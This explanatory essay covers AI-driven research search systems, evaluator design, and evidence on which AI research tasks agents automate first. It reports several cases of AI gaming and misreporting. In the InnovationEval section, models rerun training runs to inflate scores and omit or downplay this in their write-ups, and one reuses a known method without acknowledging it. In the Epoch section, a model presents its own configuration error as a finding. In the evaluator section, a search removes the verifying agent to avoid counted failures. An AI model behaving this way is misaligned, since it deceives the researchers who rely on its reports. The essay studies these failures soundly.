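The maze's walls helped the search by limiting how many new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering farther and farther outside, and the search rarely found the exit. Most interesting problems are more like the open maze. For example, a household robot could keep finding new ways to arrange the same cutlery forever.

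### OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

Open-endedness is the study of systems that keep learning or inventing indefinitely. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued that every hand-written formula for what is interesting ends up rewarding something trivial. They proposed having a language model judge what is interesting instead, because people constantly write about what interests and bores them, and the model has learned from that writing.

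OMNI chooses which tasks a game-playing agent should practise next:

1. It tests the agent on each task at intervals and keeps two running averages of the success rate, one of which reacts faster. A gap between them means that the agent is improving or forgetting, so the task is worth practising.
2. A language model reads a list of tasks the agent already does well and labels the remaining ones as interesting or boring.
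3. OMNI multiplies the boring tasks' chances of selection by 0.001.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues took 15 interesting tasks from the game and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were making equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, the interesting tasks would get 14% of the practice without the language model and 99.4% with it.

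OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone, in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. But in Crafter the researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting, and "collect seven wood" is easy to recognise as a variation on "collect wood". The experiment shows that a language model can filter out obvious repetition, which is much easier than spotting a promising research question.

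*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. It gives a language model a few related tasks from an archive, and the model proposes a new one and writes the code for a simulated world in which to attempt it, including the test for success. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive and prompts a language model to judge whether the new one is interestingly different. This check is useful because the archive is too long to fit into the prompt that proposes tasks, and because models are often better at judging a solution than at producing a good one.

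In Crafter, the game checked whether the agent had completed a task, so a poor judgement by the language model could waste practice but couldn't make a failure count as a success. OMNI-EPIC lacks that protection because the model also writes the tests. If the model's test for "climb the stairs" passes a robot that only touches the bottom step, the archive will record a skill the robot doesn't have.

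ShinkaEvolve's check on near-copies later brought the same kind of judgement into evolutionary program search.

### Language models as peer reviewers

The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied such judgements to whole research projects. A language model proposes ideas in machine learning and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then runs experiments and writes a paper. GPT-4o reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gives marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score and a decision. The system combines five reviews into a final one.

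Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers with known decisions. After adjusting for the larger number of rejections, it matched the decision 65% of the time. When NeurIPS had two human committees judge the same papers, the equivalent figure was 66%. But the reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the human committee. This matters because an automated system can produce any number of weak papers.

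The model's review scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two individual human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14 with each other. This comparison favors the model, because an average is less noisy than one person's score. If any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, one reviewer's scores should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others.

A correlation of 0.18 is a weak guide for a search. If the scores are normally distributed, the paper that the model ranks first out of 1,000 would average 0.58 standard deviations (3.24 × 0.18) above the mean human score. If people instead reviewed two random papers and kept the better one, it would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Human scores are a noisy measure of a paper's merit, so the model may judge merit better than this suggests, but nobody can tell from these data.

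Language-model judges have consistent biases as well as noise. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. But the judges' choices could depend on which answer came first. When the researchers padded answers with reworded copies of lists already in them, two weaker models preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers slightly.

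A language model judge that slightly prefers longer answers does little harm when it compares two finished ones. The same preference could add padding at every step of a search that rewrites a paper a hundred times and keeps the highest-scoring version. A surrogate has this weakness too, but researchers can refit it to results from the real evaluator. They can't do this for a judge of scientific interest, because there is no real evaluator for scientific interest.

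Language models have also judged novelty poorly. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated The AI Scientist in 2025, they found that it had labelled micro-batching, a long-established way of training neural networks, as new. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, recommend asking separately what a paper claims, whether the evidence supports it, and whether it matters. A single review score combines the answers, so a search can raise the score by making the prose clearer without making the result more important.

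### The Station

The Station, which Stephen Chung and Wenyu Du introduced in 2025, lets a group of agents choose what to investigate, without a central program assigning the work. The agents are built on different companies' models, and they run experiments and publish papers that the others can read.

In August 2026, Chung and two co-authors reported on its work in mathematics. *Descubrimiento matemático autónomo con agentes IA* (Blanco, 2026) describes how the agents worked on 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's collection and two further case studies. They improved on published results for five problems. Their results included a new infinite family of Kakeya sets and new arrangements of 604 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593. The agents also produced theorems that explain why some of the constructions work. The team released the proofs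 and checking code, so readers don't have to trust the agents' taste to accept the results.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) then removed the score. They gave six agents the main question from each of three prominent machine-learning papers, with the experimental equipment but no web access, and counted how many of each paper's findings the agents rediscovered. The table compares the Station with two other systems given the same total experiment time.

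| Question | Findings to rediscover | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network make plans? | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks remember when something happened? | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

The planning paper appeared in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. But the other systems used some of the same models and rediscovered few of the paper's results.

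Two additions were meant to make up for the missing score. A supervising agent holds the others to the research plans they propose, so that they don't drop a hard question for an easier one. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also assess its work, considering, for example, whether a human researcher in the field would find it new and important. GPT-5.5 writes all these assessments, even for agents that normally run on another model.

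When Du and Chung removed both additions together, the Station's result on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still about three times the best competing result, so most of the Station's lead came from something else, such as the mix of models or the shared papers. The drop combines the effects of both additions, so it doesn't show how much the language model's judgement contributed.

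GPT-5.5 also graded the final reports, and experts who didn't know its verdicts largely agreed with them. But the model was comparing each report with a list of known findings, which is far easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar result matters.

The agents' own taste was less impressive. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with its findings. The author rated 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details. This author was the only rater, and may have judged the proposals harshly because the planning paper had taken a different direction.

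On the memory question, many agents drifted towards increasing how much the networks could remember, whereas the original paper explained how the networks remember and forget. Du and Chung suggest that the agents found increasing memory easier because performance gave them a clear number to improve. They call this the *streetlight effect*, after the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Even agents that were free to choose their own questions tended to choose ones with an evaluator.

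In two further tasks, the agents had no earlier paper to match. In one, they studied models that misread images and found that halving the output of part of the last two layers while the model reads its prompt raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. The researchers confirmed the improvement on more data and other models, and other people had independently published a similar method. This is good evidence that agents can find something worthwhile without a score to guide them, but Du and Chung had first picked out the promising findings, and the agents had not shown that they could do this themselves.

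### Judging the direction, checking the result

A language model's judgement does the least damage when the model decides only what to try. Several systems in the table work this way, including Qiushi Engine, a group of agents that improved the lower bound on the kissing number in 19 dimensions. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces each of the engine's results to explicit arguments and finite certificates that anyone can check.

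| System | What the language model decides | What settles whether a result counts |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI in Crafter | which tasks to practise | the game's own rules |
| OMNI-EPIC | which tasks to create | a test that the model wrote |
| ShinkaEvolve | whether a near-copy is worth scoring | the problem's evaluator |
| Station, mathematics | which ideas to pursue | proofs and checking code |
| Qiushi Engine | which constructions to explore | finite certificates |
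| The AI Scientist | which ideas to pursue | a language model's review |
| Station, without a score | which questions to pursue | known findings or human readers |

An exact final check keeps out false results, but it can't reveal a good question that the language model rated as boring. The search never produces a candidate for that question, so the record doesn't show the loss. Janus sometimes ran real evaluations on candidates that its surrogates had not ranked. A search guided by a language model's ratings could likewise test some ideas that the model rated poorly, though somebody would still have to recognise a valuable result.

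### Is a solved problem the goal?

Even an exact check may measure the wrong thing. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Their statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

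The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce solutions without that work, and the medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts will replace the discussion and simplification. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has learned from it.

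Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives the best reply in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between successive cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. This got him no closer to a proof, so it would have scored zero for progress on the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials.

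Gowers disagrees that understanding is the only proper goal. He writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that universities and journals rewarded the output of papers long before AI.

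If Gowers is right, better training can't give a language model the correct taste in mathematics, because mathematicians don't share one. A model trained on their publication and hiring decisions would also learn the preference for output, which Doğan criticises. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem was worth proving can still both accept Lean's check of its proof.

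## How much human work goes into an evaluator?

Mathematicians can rely on Lean to check proofs because other people have already written Lean. For most problems, somebody has to write the evaluator and make several other decisions before the search starts. The table lists these decisions for one of the ten systems problems that Cheng and colleagues studied, which is to spread a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs. Some of the model's expert networks handle far more text than others, so a placement program makes extra copies of the busiest ones and assigns every copy to a GPU.

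| What people supply | In the expert-placement task |
|---|---|
| Problem | how many copies of each expert to make, and where to put them |
| Objective | an even load, and quick recalculation when the load shifts |
| Constraint | at least one copy of every expert |
| Test data | changing loads modelled on two public collections of text |
| Starting program | the AI company DeepSeek's published placement code |
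| Evaluator | a simulator in 168 lines of Python |
| Weights | half for balance, half for speed |

DeepSeek's program goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and assigns each to the GPU with the least work so far. It took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance of 0.66, meaning the average GPU did 66% as much work as the busiest one. An unpublished program from a leading AI lab reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds. The search took about five hours, cost under $15, and found a program that reached that balance in 1.51 milliseconds.

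The new program assigns experts to GPUs in a zigzag order. With two GPUs and loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first GPU gets 8, 5, 4 and 1, and the second gets 7, 6, 3 and 2. Both add up to 18, and the program doesn't need to compare the GPUs' loads.

Cheng and colleagues added the constraint in the table as a fix after a candidate gave zero weight to 97% of the experts. They also struggled to decide how much balance to give up for a gain in speed. Weighting the two equally doesn't settle this, because the trade-off also depends on how the evaluator converts milliseconds into a number that can be compared with balance.

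Such choices can be hard to notice in a formula. For the task of reordering a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation, the score was 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05/(1 + runtime). If the runtime is in seconds, cutting it from one second to zero adds 0.025, as much as raising the hit rate by 2.6 percentage points. Cutting it from 11 seconds to 10 adds only 0.0004. The paper describes this score as an equally weighted average, but the formula sets a different goal.

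### Hours of preparation

The five hours for expert placement cover only the automated search. In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues estimate that the researchers spent a few hours to a few days per problem on prompts, evaluators and set-up. They left this time out of their figures because it is hard to measure consistently. At $50 an hour, one eight-hour day of this work would cost $400, at least 26 times as much as the search.

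Even this estimate leaves out earlier work, because the researchers reused simulators from published papers for several of the problems. Audrey Cheng had led the paper on transaction scheduling and Shu Liu had led the one on reordering tables, so they already knew those problems well. A newcomer without a simulator would probably need much longer.

Cheng and colleagues say the set-up still takes orders of magnitude less effort than developing a solution by hand. That is plausible if the set-up takes four hours. If it takes three days, a hundredfold saving would imply 300 days of manual work, but they describe a typical systems project as lasting weeks or months.

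The researchers also asked 31 PhD students how they divide their time. The students reported spending 21.5% of it designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, the two stages that the search automates. If both stages took no time, the other 58.4% would remain, and a project would finish about 1.7 times as fast. The researchers say the search makes it neither easier nor harder to choose a problem or build an evaluator.

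Mathematical problems seem to need less preparation. Georgiev and colleagues spent at most a few hours on average preparing each one, and they expect that a conventional approach would take significantly longer to set up from scratch. At three hours each, their 67 problems would take about five working weeks. But these were hours of expert time, and the researchers report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was a specialist in the problem.

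Moving a search system to a new field can take more work. Kon and colleagues changed about 1,800 lines of DuoDiscover's code so it could design processor components, even though a public competition had already supplied the simulator and the workloads. One change stops the agent that directs the search from seeing official scores. Another stores each design's speed under three conditions separately, so the agent can change the weights and re-rank all earlier designs without simulating them again.

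Before reaching the slow simulation, each design also has to pass four checks: for access to private simulator data, forbidden commands, excessive storage and copying from eight published designs. The number of lines is a poor measure of the hours involved, since a coding agent can write 1,800 lines quickly. Foreseeing what an agent might do with access to the official scores is harder than writing the code.

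### Turning goals into a score

Suppose a search evolves programs that play a game, and the score is the number of matches won out of ten. Many programs will win exactly six, and the search can't tell which of them came close to winning a seventh. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends using points as a tie-breaker:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

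The table shows why w has to be small.

| Program | Matches won | Share of points | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 40% | 6.20 | 8.0 |
| B | 6 | 70% | 6.35 | 9.5 |
| C | 7 | 30% | 7.15 | 8.5 |

With w = 0.5, the program with the most wins ranks first, and points decide the order of the other two. With w = 5, program B ranks first, and the search will favor programs that collect more points even if they win less.

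Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar choice when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other. They could have counted the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful.

Quantities on different scales need more care. If a score subtracts latency in milliseconds from accuracy between 0 and 1, saving two milliseconds counts for more than going from no right answers to all of them. Google Cloud suggests first dividing each metric by its value for the starting program, so that every metric begins at 1, and then applying weights. Very small scores also need rescaling, because the language model reads them in its prompt and may not recognize the difference between 0.0000001 and 0.00000001.

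Some goals work better as limits. For example, a shop that wants to keep goods available without holding too much stock can maximise availability within a fixed stock budget, which avoids having to weight one goal against the other. But Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* notes that this may take several searches with different budgets to find out how much availability each one allows.

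Google Cloud's guidance on scoring wrong programs is inconsistent. One page tells customers to give any wrong program a failure score, however fast it is. Another recommends partial credit for passing some of the tests, and even for partly meeting constraints that the final program must satisfy. Customers who give partial credit during the search and reject wrong programs only at the end still have to decide how much credit to give, since too much would let a fast, wrong program outrank a slow, correct one.

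Customers usually can't get all of this right the first time. Google Cloud says it may take two or three trial runs to calibrate the weight of a secondary score. Its *Experimentation best practices* recommends budgets of at least about 100 programs, and advises customers to revise the problem description or penalties if there is no clear trend after about 1,550 evaluations. At ten minutes per evaluation, with 30 running at a time, those evaluations would take almost nine hours. With a ten-hour simulation, three trial runs of 100 candidates each would use 3,000 machine-hours before the real search began.

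### Errors in the answer key

Some evaluators compare a candidate's answer with a person's answer, which may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine several physics benchmarks. One contained 230 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. The audit attributed 86 apparent failures to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the models. Specialists also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another benchmark, on condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and removed one.

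Similarly, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found mistakes in the human solutions to *TheoPhysEval*, a set of unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Because of these mistakes, they had first marked several correct answers wrong.

An evaluator with a wrong reference answer will reject the right answer every time, even if it is fast and free of noise. Checking only the questions where a model's answer differs from the reference answer will find some of these errors, but it will miss any that the model shares, perhaps because it learned from the same flawed source. The specialists in condensed matter theory avoided this problem by reviewing every question, which takes far more expert time.

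A circle-packing evaluator doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the circles directly and needs no reference answer. If people can state the properties of a good solution, writing a check for those properties may be safer than solving the problem themselves and storing their answer as a reference.

### Agents that find something to optimise

AlphaEvolve's users have to decide which code to improve, and in a large code base that can be a research task in itself. *Spotlights* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a code base and a broad goal, such as faster responses, and returns a list of places where a change might help. One agent divides the code into modules. Others read the modules, propose places to change and revise each other's lists. An optional step searches papers and documentation for relevant techniques.

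Across three projects, Spotlights found seven of the nine places that experts had picked, but its lists of suggestions were long. For one project, it found five of seven places in a list of 100, with only two in the top ten. For another, the only place experts had picked ranked 57th of 261. A suggestion counted as a match if it overlapped the expert's choice by even one line, so a longer list was also more likely to match by luck.

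The quality of the suggestions fell quickly down the list. In a project on a blockchain system's reliability, the list had 119 suggestions. Seven of the top ten met the researchers' thresholds for correctness and severity, but only two of the next ten did.

Five runs on a document-search program cost between $131 and $165 each, roughly ten times the spending limit for the expert-placement search. Finding targets in the code cost only about $5.75 per run, not counting the initial map of the code. Most of the money went to developing proposals and linking them to published techniques, so a team that only wanted a list of targets could spend much less.

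Barzelay and colleagues had CORAL implement one suggested change to software that converts page images into text. The change, to how the software manages memory and processor threads, cut the median running time from 151.0 to 135.0 seconds without reducing accuracy. People had set the goal, picked this suggestion from a list of 126 and ruled out any loss of accuracy. Measuring accuracy also required reference text for the pages.

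### Who checks an evaluator that an agent wrote?

Coding agents can write evaluators too. Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* say that customers can build the evaluator by hand or have a coding agent do it. Google supplies instructions for these agents, which according to its *Use AlphaEvolve* page cover the whole process, from designing an experiment to putting the best program into use. The instructions support only Python, and Google has tested them on one section of code at a time.

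This saves typing, but somebody still has to know what the evaluator should measure. An agent can't work out from the code alone that a company would accept slower responses in return for lower electricity bills. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future systems could infer such trade-offs from people's choices between pairs of solutions. AlphaEvolve's customers can already make such choices for goals they can't put into a formula.

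Using the same model for both jobs can also put the same mistake in both the program and the evaluator. For example, the model may write a placement program that omits rarely used experts, which still need a copy, and an evaluator that accepts the omission. A person could test the evaluator with a few programs of known quality, including a deliberately broken one, but has to think of the right way to break it.

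An independent measure can also expose a bad evaluator. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a search redesigned a team of AI agents that writes software. The score was 1/(1 + F), where F was the number of failures that an automatic annotator found in the agents' teamwork. Two searches with limited freedom raised the team's success rate on a separate programming benchmark from 40% to 47% and 53%. A third search, which could also change which agents were on the team, removed the agent that verified the work, since without verification there could be no verification failures. The benchmark, which people also had to build, revealed the problem when the success rate fell to 30%.

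None of these projects measured the total human hours with and without automated search. The evidence suggests that people spend much less time writing and testing candidates, and that a larger share of their remaining time goes to specifying the goal and reviewing the results. Reusing an evaluator saves the work of building a new one for each search, but any mistake in it affects every search. Oved and colleagues used a transaction-scheduling evaluator with a missing check in 120 runs, and they had to audit the results to find the problem.

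## Do evaluators predict which AI research is automated first?

If people still have to set the goal and judge the results, AI may take over those parts of research last. AI research is convenient for testing this idea because it includes tasks that a program can score within a minute and others that nobody knows how to score.

The hypothesis is that, among AI research tasks that are equally hard for people, agents will take over those with fast, exact scores first. An agent has taken over a task once it can do the work to a professional standard without help, and the time a person would need is a rough measure of difficulty. Tasks with fast, exact scores should come first because they give an agent quicker and more reliable feedback.

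| Order | Task | What shows how good an attempt was | Wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing GPU kernels | correctness tests and running time | seconds to minutes |
| 2 | Speeding up the training of a small model | the model's quality after a fixed time | minutes to hours |
| 3 | Finding better training recipes | benchmark scores, which vary with the random seed | hours to weeks |
| 4 | Interpreting results | the judgement of experts | days to months |
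| 5 | Choosing research questions | how useful the answers turn out to be | years |

Evidence would count against the hypothesis if it showed agents staying poor at a task with a good evaluator, or mastering an unscored task before a scored one that takes people just as long. The hypothesis is about the general order, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it, but many would. Researchers also have to rate the evaluators before looking at the results. Otherwise they could easily explain away a surprise by deciding that a task's evaluator was better or worse than it had seemed.

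### Three views of what sets the order

The best argument for evaluators is that a score helps both to train the model and to search among its attempts. On a task without a score, an agent has only what it learned elsewhere. The hypothesis extends Wei's verifier's law. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. He also thinks digital technology is ahead of physical technology because iteration is faster.

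Others expect skill at checkable tasks to carry over to other tasks. To speed up a kernel, a model has to guess what is slowing it down, test the guess and drop it if it is wrong. Interpreting a strange experimental result takes similar skills. OpenAI's model proved general theorems from single prompts, without an evaluator built for each problem, which shows that skill can carry over at least within mathematics. On this view, as models improve, agents should get better even at research that nobody finds a way to score.

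A third group holds that research judgement gets its feedback too slowly for this kind of learning. A researcher who finishes two projects a year for 30 years sees 60 outcomes, while a loop that scores one experiment every five minutes produces 60 in five hours. Each research outcome is also hard to learn from, since a failed project may have had a good question and bad data. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can't "hill-climb" their way to choosing hypotheses or recognising when an approach has failed and they should start over. People do acquire research judgement from just as few outcomes, which is a problem for this view. They also learn from supervisors and from other people's mistakes, and a model can read about far more of those mistakes than any student can.

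All three views are compatible with agents being better today at scored tasks than at unscored ones. They differ more over whether that would change with a new evaluator, a stronger model, or neither.

### Autoresearch and other scored successes

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each version trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The evaluator then measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Autoresearch keeps the change if this number falls and reverts it otherwise.

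Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, according to the website Garry's List, which shows a series of 83 experiments with 15 kept improvements. One of these halved the text the model processes before each update, so it could make more updates in five minutes. That change could easily have helped only because the run was short, since a setting that helps a model learn quickly at first may not help it later.

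*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that improvements found on 12-layer models also worked on 24-layer ones. They cut the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. People still chose the objective and the constraints.

Kirgis and colleagues list further successes on automatically scored tasks. Agents beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Other agents improved the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop like Karpathy's. In alignment research, agents outperformed humans at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, though the human comparison was limited in scope.

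These cases fit the hypothesis, but older ones show that a score isn't sufficient. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave agents seven machine-learning research competitions with objective metrics, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between the starting solution and the top human entrants. That agent used an experimental Gemini model that is now long out of date, so the number doesn't describe current agents. But the result suggests that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can make use of a score.

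Scored tasks can also differ greatly in difficulty. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks based on research on language models, including collecting and filtering training data. Agents did better on tasks that mainly required coding than on those that required designing an algorithm or planning over a long period. Every task had a score, so having a score can't explain the difference.

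### InnovationEval

Finding a new training method falls near the middle of the predicted order, because a program can score the result but each attempt takes a lot of computing. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on this task in InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises. Agents had to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training, that beats a strong baseline.

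The researchers already knew a good answer from a recent human-written paper. It was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper in training and had no internet access. Each model got 3,000 GPU-hours, and Epoch compared their gains over the baseline with SDPO's.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from rerunning almost identical training runs. Counting only the legitimate part and comparing scores after similar elapsed time, Sol achieved 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

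Both models used the reruns to inflate their scores. Both noted in their transcripts that a lucky run could make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and for only some of the metrics. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So the lack of a good idea can't be the whole explanation, because these models had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well.

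Under the hypothesis, we would expect the agents to fail at this task, because its numerical score was slow and noisy. With 3,000 GPU-hours, autoresearch could run 36,000 five-minute experiments. If one post-training run took 100 GPU-hours, the same budget would cover 30. But the failure would also be unsurprising if inventing a training method were harder than tuning one. The target was also demanding, since SDPO is a published success and many human attempts to improve on a strong baseline never become papers. A random group of researchers with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it.

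### Epoch's study of its own work

Epoch has also tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the models' work with the rubrics it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to the model.

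*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when it should have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. No program would have given it a low score for this mistake, but a person reading the results would probably have noticed it at once.

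Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, even though no exact score exists for a good chart. It dropped this task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. On a harder design task, the same model had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a cluttered graph that showed too much. Both tasks depend on human judgement, so something other than the evaluator must explain the difference in results.

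In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

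The two leading models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 points apart on real work. Such a large gap would be surprising if skill on checkable tests carried over smoothly to everything else. However, if the two rounds are comparable, the Claude family gained 17 points in about a month on work that has no exact score, while the GPT family gained nothing. Some carry-over is clearly possible, but a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee it.

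Models may also be closer to the standard than their failure to meet it on any task suggests. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, it meets all ten on 1.3% of attempts, at 82% on 14%, and at 95% on 60%. Real rubric items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be passing mostly the easy ones. Still, steady improvement on individual items could look like no progress for years and then like sudden automation.

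### Handing over a whole research question

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations to test an agent on the kind of research predicted to be automated last. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the main question from each of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS. It had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, additional money for GPUs, and access to the open web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

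The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the original authors, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. The main weakness was how the agents tested and reported their ideas. They used small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then dropped the ideas and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

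The agents used AI reviewers as a kind of evaluator for their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so the feedback didn't help much even though it was fast and often right. This is some evidence against the idea that unscored research is hard only because feedback is slow or missing. However, a written review is less useful than a graded score because it doesn't show which of two weak plans is better.

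Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When one of the questions was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures occurred. Both models are older than the ones in Epoch's November study.

Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who didn't know their origin. One of three manuscripts from AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues give such results little weight, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

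The agents' performance also doesn't match the end of the predicted order, where interpreting results is automated before choosing questions. In both the shadow evaluations and Epoch's study, agents were better at proposing promising directions than at designing experiments to test them and interpreting the results. But proposing a direction is easier than choosing the best one, and the expert who rated the Station's proposals thought most dealt with minor details.

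### What OpenAI reports about its own research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The hypothesis predicts this division of labour, but "well-defined" covers more than tasks with an exact score.

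OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly under-specified prompt". According to The Decoder, the prompt told Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, launch the training script and make sure it was running properly. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that this saved researchers several weeks. But running an existing process, as Sol did, is very different from inventing a new one, which InnovationEval required.

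In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates also vary by the kind of work, in a way that is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and answers users' requests. Under the hypothesis, serving code should be automated first, because programs can test and time it, whereas monitoring a training run is partly a matter of judgement.

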